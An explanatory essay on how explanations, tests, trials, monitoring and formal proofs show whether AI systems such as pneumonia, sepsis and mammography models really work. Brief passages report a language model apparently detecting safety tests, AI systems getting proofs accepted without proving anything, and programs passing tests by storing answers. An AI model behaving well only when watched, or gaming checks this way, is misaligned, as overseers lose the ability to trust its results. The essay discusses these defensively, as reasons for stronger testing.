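In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe the outcome in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted facts about a patient. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk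 than a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5.)

The project also tried a less accurate system that learned readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The rule matched the data, but it looked wrong because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than average. A model used to decide whom to admit has to predict what would happen without that care, and one that followed the rule might send asthmatic patients home.

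Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the fault, because the rule was true of those patients too. People needed a readable rule to suspect the fault and knowledge of how hospitals treated asthma to confirm it.

The researchers assumed the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered risk, though they could have checked by changing "asthma" to "no asthma" in some records and comparing the predictions. They knew several ways to repair this fault, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what similar faults remained, for example in predictions for pregnant women. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but they only had to change one weight to fix it.

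Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate readable model to 14,199 of the project's patients. It adds up separate curves, which anyone can inspect:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for a few pairs of features

Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, which nobody had noticed in the original project. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but say that this needs investigation. An expert can redraw the asthma curve so that asthma raises the predicted risk, but it is hard to tell from the records how much to raise it, because most of the asthmatic patients in them received intensive care.

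Whether the pattern is a fault depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unrepaired model is a good one for health insurers, who want to know what usually happens to such patients, including the effects of treatment.

### Snow behind the wolves

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier then labelled new photographs by whether they had snow or a light background.

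Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of the classifier's answers. It was wrong on two, mistaking a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered both questions again after seeing LIME's explanations.

| | Before the explanations | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
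| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped, but the conditions were favourable. The two errors already pointed to snow, and nearly half the students had thought of it before they saw any explanation. No comparison group spent longer looking at the photographs without explanations. The students also never judged a sound classifier, so the explanations might have lowered their trust in a good one too.

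Another experiment in the same paper, closer to ordinary use, compared two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. One was trained on the original posts, which contained giveaways such as authors' names, and the other on posts with many of the giveaways removed. The first was more accurate on further posts from the same collection (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on websites about the two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%).

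People without expertise in machine learning generally picked the better classifier after comparing explanations. Others improved the worse one by marking words in its explanations that it should ignore, although they did not know about the websites used for testing. A developer relying on accuracy on the original collection would have chosen the wrong classifier. The explanations revealed the problem, and the test on websites confirmed it.

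### A source tag and a metal token

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a neural network with an older type of image classifier. Both recognised horses about equally well on a standard collection of photographs, so the fault was visible in their heat maps but not in their scores. The network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag giving the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and the tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

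The researchers then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the older classifier labelled the car a horse.

The paper's title refers to Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Šekrst and Geld recount that Pfungst had people ask Hans questions they could not answer themselves. Hans failed, because he had been reading cues in the questioner's posture. Pfungst needed a hypothesis and a test to discover this, but he did not need an explanation of what went on inside the horse.

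*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) takes an optimistic view of the source-tag case, arguing that in extreme cases an explanation can expose this kind of misbehaviour from a single test image. The neural network in the same study is a reason for caution, because Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected heat maps for all 20 types of object by hand and missed a fault in it. They noticed the fault only when software grouped similar heat maps. The network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding that made the images square, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane photographs. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's answers.

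Explanations played a much smaller part in another well-known case. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from these two systems but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. A rule that ignored the image and used only each system's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861 on the new X-rays from the first two systems, so recognising the hospital system would have helped the network a great deal.

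To test whether a network could recognise the hospital system an X-ray came from, the researchers trained a second one to do so. It was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from the original two systems. Its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. This showed one way to recognise a hospital system, but not that the pneumonia network used the token. Covering the token would probably not have done much to hide the source, because in a sample of NIH X-rays, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in each image were individually enough to identify it.

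The researchers settled the question by training networks to detect pneumonia on sets of X-rays that each had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but different rates at the two hospital systems.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The Indiana figures have a margin of error of about 0.09 either way, because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. Even so, it is clear that the better a hospital's identity predicted pneumonia, the more the network's score on hospitals it had trained on overstated its performance elsewhere.

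### Heat maps over the right part of the chest

A heat map shows where on an X-ray a model found its evidence, but not what the evidence was. A map that highlights the corner of the image looks suspicious, but one that highlights the lungs looks reassuring even if the model relied on the wrong evidence there. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) takes a sceptical view of such methods in medicine.

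Zech and colleagues describe a fault that a heat map could hide. Doctors treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by putting a tube into the chest. These tubes often appear in the NIH X-rays labelled "pneumothorax", so a network could learn to detect the tube and then miss emergency patients who have not yet been given a tube. A heat map over the affected side of the chest would look right whether the network had detected the collapsed lung or the tube. Even external validation might not expose the fault, since other hospitals use the same tubes, but a test on X-rays taken before treatment would.

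Sometimes a heat map does not suggest a hypothesis about what a model relies on. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, physicians examined maps for a model that infers a person's sex from a recording of the heart's electrical activity, a task doctors do not know how to do. They could not name any medically meaningful part of the recording that the model consistently reacted to. Earlier research had suggested a slope in each heartbeat, but the maps did not consistently highlight it.

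Heat maps can also highlight the wrong part of an image. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a comparison in which they were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease on X-rays. Some clinics already use such maps for quality assurance.

Clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps from *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 chest X-ray model, and rated their plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average. In 93% of cases, the map focused at least partly on the lungs or chest. But all 100 maps came from correctly classified images, so the review cannot show whether maps for wrong answers look less plausible. A network that detected chest tubes could also do well in such a review, because the tubes are in the chest. The reviewers also found that 9% of the maps highlighted visible artefacts. This finding is more useful than the ratings, because researchers can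 remove the artefacts and see whether the model's answers change.

### Cues that nobody suspects

In most of these cases, somebody could recognise the false cue once an explanation highlighted it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations help people who do not know what to look for. They added cues to hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs so that each cue went with one answer. For example, they put a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. Other cues were a striped pattern and a blurred background.

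To check that each model had learned its cue, the researchers added the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted a model as faulty if adding its cue switched its answer to the cued class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if none of the cues did so more than 10% of the time.

The researchers then gave images with the tag to both kinds of model. They measured how closely each heat map resembled a map that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0.

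| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty / sound | Knee X-rays, faulty / sound | Dogs, faulty / sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. The maps highlighted the tag for faulty models, but they often highlighted it almost as strongly for models that ignored it. For dogs, the plain gradient produced a closer match for the sound model than for the faulty one. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it, which is why the edited horse photographs mattered. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

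If the user's images don't contain the tag, the map can't highlight it. Maps from faulty and sound models differed on such images, but a user with only one model can't make that comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested a method that measures how sensitive an answer is to a concept, such as "hospital tag", which the user defines with example images. The method gave fewer false alarms and detected the tag and the stripes, but only when the researchers tested for them. Someone who checked only medical concepts, such as particular bones, would have found nothing unusual.

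Finally, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible false cues. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
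| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, heat maps and concept tests lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4. Adebayo and colleagues are therefore slightly too harsh when they conclude that no method was effective in that case. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a reviewer who is unsure may still approve a faulty model. Only people who had both a warning and the concept test clearly rejected it.

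*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task and argues, more hopefully, that some may reveal unknown cues. However, a person may overlook a difference that a score can measure.

### From a suspicion to a test

Explanations were most useful in these cases when they gave people something specific to test. The heat map of the horse photograph suggested removing the tag, and in 2026 descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's internal state led researchers to search its training data for translated prompts with untranslated responses. Such a lead can be valuable even if the explanation is only partly faithful, because the test will show whether the lead was right, and if it was wrong, researchers lose the time they spent checking it.

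Finding no fault is harder to interpret. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model relies on a false cue, and uses a method that never gives false alarms. If the method detects 90% of such cues, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 4%. If it detects only 20%, the chance is still about 26%. An auditor can learn the detection rate by planting cues, as Adebayo and colleagues did, but the rate for a visible tag is weak evidence of the rate for a blurred background.

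These cases cannot show how often explanations expose faults in practice, because researchers are more likely to publish a striking example, such as a classifier that mistook a sports car for a horse, than a suspicious heat map that turned out to mean nothing. The faults that explanations missed are even harder to count, because somebody has to discover them another way first.

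## Tests, trials and monitoring as evidence that a system works

People can test whether a system works without knowing how it works. To show that it solves its intended problem, they have to measure the right outcome, on the right cases, in real use, and find that people are better off for using it. A system can meet some of these conditions and fail others, as the pneumonia models of the 1990s did. They were accurate on the right patients but predicted the wrong outcome for deciding whom to admit.

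The table lists five kinds of evidence that a mole classifier works, roughly from weakest to strongest. Monitoring comes last because it can reveal faults that appear only after a trial ends, but it can't replace the trial.

| Evidence | Example | Fault it can catch | Fault it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out test | New photographs from the same clinic | The classifier memorized its training photographs | It detects the ink that this clinic uses |
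| External validation | Photographs from other clinics | It detects something peculiar to the first clinic | It detects something that all clinics do |
| Altered cases | The same moles with ink added or removed | It relies on ink | It relies on a cue that nobody thought to alter |
| Randomized trial | Patients whose doctors do or do not see its answers | Doctors use it badly, or its answers don't help patients | Harm that is rare, late or confined to other settings |
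| Monitoring | Records of routine use | A new camera or a software update makes it worse | Harm that nobody records or traces to the classifier |

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo explains in *Severe Testing* (2025) why some of these tests are stronger evidence than others. A claim passes a severe test if the results agree with it and would probably have been worse if the claim had been false.

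Suppose a clinic marks every melanoma with ink but leaves harmless moles unmarked, and a classifier labels 95% of the clinic's new photographs correctly. The claim that the classifier is usually right about this clinic's photographs has passed a severe test, because a classifier that was often wrong would have scored lower. But the test doesn't show whether the classifier recognises melanoma, because one that recognised only ink would have scored at least as well.

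Mayo also warns against testing a claim against just one rival. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black" and so favours "90% of swans are white", but it hardly tests the figure of 90%. Similarly, a high score refutes the idea that a classifier is guessing, but it doesn't show which of the remaining possibilities is true.

### What 300 correct answers show

For a held-out test, developers set some cases aside before training and try the system on them afterwards. Suppose it makes no mistakes in 300 independent cases. If its true failure rate were 1%, the probability of such a clean record would be

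0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make the record even less likely, so the result supports a failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. The general rule is that n cases without a failure support a rate below about 3 ÷ n. A single failure in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The cases have to be independent. If the 300 photographs came from 30 patients, and the classifier always got either all or none of a patient's photographs right, there would be only 30 independent cases and the limit would be about 10%.

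The limit also applies only to cases like those in the sample. If all 300 photographs were of adults, a classifier could get every one right and still fail on every child. If children then made up 2% of its patients, it would fail at least 2% of the time.

Testing for rare disasters takes far more cases. To support a claim that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, testers need about 30,000 cases without a failure, and for once in a million they need about 3 million. They can instead create a dangerous situation deliberately and see how the system handles it, but they have to think of the situation first, and the test doesn't measure how often it will occur. Developers can also limit the damage from a failure, for example by leaving the final decision to a person.

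More test cases will not reveal a flaw that the training and test data share. If the doctor who labelled both sets mistook one kind of harmless mole for melanoma, the classifier could learn the mistake and the test would count it as a correct answer. Testers need a separate source for the right answers, such as a biopsy.

### Calibration

Many systems also report how confident they are. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. To check this, a tester could collect 100 such answers. Because of chance, a calibrated system would usually get between about 72 and 88 of them right, but a result of 60 would show that the system is overconfident. The tester has to check other levels of confidence separately, because overconfidence at one level can cancel out underconfidence at another.

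A calibrated system may still be useless. If 3% of a hospital's patients develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, a system that gives every patient a 3% risk is perfectly calibrated but can't help a doctor decide which patients to watch. AUC, the ranking measure used for the pneumonia models, doesn't measure calibration. Halving every risk estimate would ruin the calibration but leave the AUC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order.

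### A sepsis model in other hospitals

External validation means testing a system on data from places or times other than those used to build it. Systems often perform worse on such data. Ridley's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* describes a review of 86 image-reading algorithms, of which more than 80% did worse on external data and 24% did substantially worse.

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a logistic regression model that warns hospital staff about sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. When outside researchers tested it, its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). One suspected reason for the poor results is the model's use of antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics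 when they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well in some tests by repeating their suspicion.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 and reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests. Wong, Currey and colleagues then tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. For each health system, the researchers found the alert threshold at which the model flagged 60% of the sepsis cases in their analysis.

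| Health system | Alert threshold | AUC | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 20% |

The AUCs were similar to Epic's or higher, and the new version beat the old one everywhere. However, each health system had first adjusted the model using its own past records, so these results are weak evidence of how it would perform without that step. The thresholds also show that the same score meant different things in different places. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 could miss many of the patients that Michigan caught with a threshold of 14.

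A model with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms when a condition is rare. Of every 1,000 visits in the Michigan analysis, about 41 involved sepsis, and the model flagged 25 of them. It also flagged 17% of the other 959, or about 163. So only 25 of the 188 flagged visits, or 13%, involved sepsis.

The last column concerns whether the test covered the right cases. The researchers followed Epic's advice and left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because early scores were unreliable. Counting those patients as missed lowers the share of Michigan's sepsis cases that the model flagged from 60% to about 42%.

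The right outcome is also hard to measure. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so a patient whose infection nobody noticed would count as healthy. To find out whether the new model was merely repeating doctors' suspicions, they tested it using only scores from before staff had first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a related blood test. The AUC fell by no more than 0.03, which is good evidence that the model was not merely repeating those suspicions.

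### One model with two very different scores

Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version, without local adjustment, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. The AUC was either 0.86 or 0.62, depending on how they scored the same predictions.

The higher figure comes from a common method that uses one score per stay: the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. Hospital staff can't choose scores this way, because they don't know who will develop sepsis or when. For the lower figure, the researchers went through each stay hour by hour and checked whether a recent high score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. By this measure, the model gave about 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with 6 under the common method.

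Many hospitals silence further alerts for some hours after the first. When the researchers simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing, probably because early false alerts silenced later correct ones. The model's predictions hadn't changed, so a test under the conditions of use has to include how the hospital handles alerts.

Neither study measured whether patients were better off. An accurate warning system might not reduce deaths, for example if staff ignore the alerts or would have noticed the sepsis anyway.

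### Altered cases

Testers can also change cases so that a shortcut and the intended method give different answers, as researchers did when they removed the source tag from the horse photograph. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, did this with six models that accept images. They selected 175 multiple-choice medical questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the picture and 37.7% without it, although random guessing would give 20%.

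The wrong options seem to have helped GPT-5 answer without the picture. When the researchers replaced all four with options from unrelated questions, its score fell to 20%. The model may have learned which answers tend to be right in such a list, or seen some of these questions during training, since many medical test questions are public. In either case, an ordinary test would have credited it with reading the picture. Using new, unpublished questions would reduce the chance that a model had seen them in training.

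In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the pictures in 40 questions with ones that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they describe as a collapse. But a model that ignored the picture would give the same answer to both versions of a question and could be right only once, so its two scores could total at most 100%. GPT-5's total 135%, so the picture must have influenced its answers to at least 35% of the questions. The new pictures may also have been harder to read.

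Tests with altered cases can mislead testers who measure only whether a model's answers stay the same. A model that gives the same useless answer to every version of a case would score as perfectly stable. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports a similar problem, in which reassuring stability scores hid a breakdown in the models' performance. It also reports that extra medical training made models less logically stable and less fair.

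### Why trials compare random groups

None of these tests measures what happens when people use a system. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so a hospital that relied on that score would have expected a large improvement.

Comparing results with and without a system in ordinary practice is not enough either. In a blog post, *The AI/ML Wars*, Mayo considers the argument that patients should prefer a machine with a 90% success rate to a doctor with an 80% rate, and points out that the hardest patients may go to the doctor. Suppose the machine and the doctor are equally good, and each succeeds with 95% of easy patients and 50% of hard ones. If nine in ten of the machine's patients are easy, its success rate will be about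 90%. If only two in three of the doctor's patients are easy, the doctor's rate will be 80%. Random assignment prevents this distortion by giving the machine and the doctor a similar mix of patients.

### A trial of AI in breast screening

The best-known trial of this kind is MASAI, a Swedish study of AI in breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how the trial changed this:

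1. After a woman's mammogram, a computer randomly assigned her to AI-supported or standard reading. Neither she nor the person taking the images knew which.
2. In the AI group, a neural network called Transpara scored the risk of cancer from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists saw the score and, for scores of 8 or more, marks on suspicious areas. They made the final decision about whether to call the woman back.

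The marks resemble a heat map, but the trial's conclusions don't depend on whether they were faithful. The researchers also wanted the scores to make radiologists more alert when the risk was high and help them raise fewer false alarms when it was low. They planned to consider stopping the trial if the AI group's detection rate was below 3 cancers per 1,000 women.

The trial included 105,934 women, and its main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. These cancers tend to be more aggressive, and some are cancers that radiologists missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the same women.

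| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. The trial's goal was to show that AI-supported reading led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its goal.

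This was a severe test of the claim that AI-supported reading does not raise interval cancers by 20% or more, because a result this good would have had only about a 2% chance if it did. But with no true difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 41% of the time, so the trial did not severely test the claim that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count (82 interval cancers against 93), but the trial is not strong enough evidence that AI reduces them.

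The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all cancers, including interval cancers. For the AI group this is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Most of the improvement came from the larger number found at screening. In total, doctors found about 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the other, although randomly assigned groups should have had about the same number. The extra cancers might otherwise have appeared more than two years later, and finding those early could save lives. But some might never have caused harm, and treating them would not have helped those women.

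The evidence is mixed on whether finding these extra cancers benefits patients. In the interim analysis, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue and might never do so. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel notes that most of the extra cancers in the later analysis were small and invasive but had not reached the lymph nodes, and thinks this points to a real benefit. Sánchez observes that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

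Even so, the trial showed that radiologists using the network could do far less reading and find more cancers without raising more false alarms. Showing this required no explanation of the network, because random assignment made the groups alike in everything except how radiologists read the mammograms. The results hold for the women in the trial, whatever the network was detecting.

The trial's results may not hold elsewhere. One centre read all the mammograms, which came from one type of machine, and most of its radiologists were experienced. If the network relied on something peculiar to that machine, the trial would not have revealed it. Newer research will help with some of these limits. England is starting a trial at 30 sites, according to The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial is planned to include nearly 700,000 women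 over three years, according to CNA's report with the same title.

A trial provides evidence only about what it compares. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, in which AI identified women at high risk despite a clear mammogram. Those who had an extra MRI scan had less than a fifth as many "early detection failures" as those who did not. This is evidence that such women benefit from a scan, but not that AI selects them better than another method would.

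### Monitoring after release

Developers update their systems, so the version tested in a trial can soon be out of date. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared it with version 2.1 on past mammograms and found that the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. It did no better on interval cancers (44.5% against 45.0%). Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms so that they could test later versions on them. Such tests are an easy way to detect a version that performs worse, but they can't show how radiologists will react to the new scores.

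Hospitals can also run a system silently before they rely on it, as the hospitals in Tuttle and colleagues' study did when they recorded the sepsis scores without showing them to staff. The records show how the system performs on local patients, and nobody acts on a wrong alert in the meantime.

Once a system is in use, monitoring works best for faults that are common and quick to appear. A clinic that usually sees 10 failures a month will soon notice if the number doubles to 20. Interval cancers are harder to monitor. A clinic that screens 10,000 women a year would expect about 18, but chance alone could move the number between roughly 10 and 26, so the clinic could not detect a 20% increase, to about 21, from one year's figures. It would also have to wait up to two years for those figures. The MASAI trial needed 100,000 women because interval cancers are so rare.

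In the meantime, clinics can monitor measures that are available sooner, such as the share of women called back. During MASAI, the researchers checked that this share did not fall below its earlier level of about 2.1%, since a fall could mean that radiologists were missing cancers. But the share could stay the same even if radiologists were calling back the wrong women.

People's behaviour may change too. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on AI once studies have shown it to be safe. Sánchez describes a possible example from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. In one trial, AI assistance raised the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another study, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced, but in only 22.4% when they worked without it after using it routinely.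 That study had no control group, so something else may have caused the fall. A short trial would probably miss such a loss of skill, but a hospital could detect it by occasionally measuring how well its doctors work without AI.

### Models that recognise a test

A mammography network receives only an image and cannot detect whether it is in a trial. A language model may detect a test from clues in its instructions, as Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have done in some safety tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would still pass, so the tests it passes are not a severe test of its behaviour in real use. Even 300 safe answers would then give an auditor little evidence about real use.

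Testers can suppress the internal state that seems to track testing. They can also build tests from real requests, so that the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. Monitoring real conversations avoids artificial tests, but it finds misbehaviour only after it has happened, and only if the monitor can recognise it.

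## Proofs and answers that can be checked without trusting the explanation

Suppose somebody asks a language model for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. The model answers 83 and 97, and explains that every number ending in 1 has a factor ending in 3. The explanation is false (the only factors of 121 are 1, 11 and 121), but the answer is right, because 83 × 97 is 8,051. This check works wherever the numbers came from, and it settles this case for certain, whereas statistical tests can only estimate how often a system is right.

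Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, whether or not it can find them quickly. Sudoku is one example. Often, though, the quick check can confirm a proposed solution but can't show that there is no better one, or that no solution exists. If a model proposes a delivery route of 95 km, adding up the distances confirms the length but not that no other route is shorter. Similarly, a multiplication can't confirm that a number has no factors other than 1 and itself. Claims that something is impossible, or true in every case, usually need a proof.

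### How a computer checks a proof

A proof in ordinary prose can persuade experts and still be wrong, because its author leaves out steps that seem obvious and readers have to judge whether they are. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by AI. Three of them have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of those three came with a computer-checkable proof, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog. Another of the papers gave a faster way to multiply very large numbers. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) wrote that he found the result plausible but had not checked most of the details. His opinion is well informed, since he helped to discover the previous fastest method, but it does not establish that the proof is correct.

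A formal proof leaves nothing out. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, normally by a computer. For the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even, this works roughly as follows:

1. The author states the claim in a precise language: for all whole numbers m and n, there is a whole number k such that 2m + 2n = 2k.
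2. The author supplies a proof: let k be m + n, and use the rule that 2 × (m + n) = 2m + 2n.
3. A small program called the kernel confirms that every step follows from a permitted rule. If the author had chosen m × n for k, the kernel would have rejected the proof.

Lean is the most popular language among mathematicians for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel checks everything, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. Subramanian (2026) notes in *Lean* that this makes the design well suited to AI.

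Formal proofs used to be rare because they took so much work. The proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had generated in 11 days.

### Faults in the checker

An AI system may find a way to get a proof accepted without proving anything. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, and describes increasingly strict checks. For example, Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. A theorem can look finished while relying on an earlier result that contains this placeholder, so users should list all the theorem's assumptions. In the strictest check, someone writes the theorem's statement separately from the proof.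 The Comparator tool then builds the proof in an isolated environment, runs it through Lean's kernel again and confirms that it proves exactly that statement.

The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the kernel accepted it because of a missing check. A week-old version of a second, independently written checker also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. De Moura, who created Lean, says the developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the bug report.

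In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that week that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error the kernel had missed. But when the developers searched for more kernel bugs, with help from an OpenAI system specialized in cybersecurity, the second checker caught every one they found. So a second checker adds protection, as long as people keep both checkers up to date.

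### The specification gap

A perfect kernel would still confirm only the statement it received. The specification gap is the difference between the property that somebody tested or proved and the problem people wanted solved. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts lists, and proves that the output is always in order:

first item ≤ second item ≤ … ≤ last item

A program that returns an empty list for every input satisfies this, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The company must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. If it didn't require the same number of each item, the program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3.

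Software tests usually leave more unchecked than proofs do, because they cover only some inputs. If the company tests a sorting program on ten lists, the program can pass by storing the ten right answers and returning nonsense for every other list. Training that rewards an AI system for passing those tests would reward this trick as much as a real solution. Testing the program on new lists would expose the trick. For sorting, the company could also check that every list the program returns in use is in order and has no missing items, and then it wouldn't need to trust the program.

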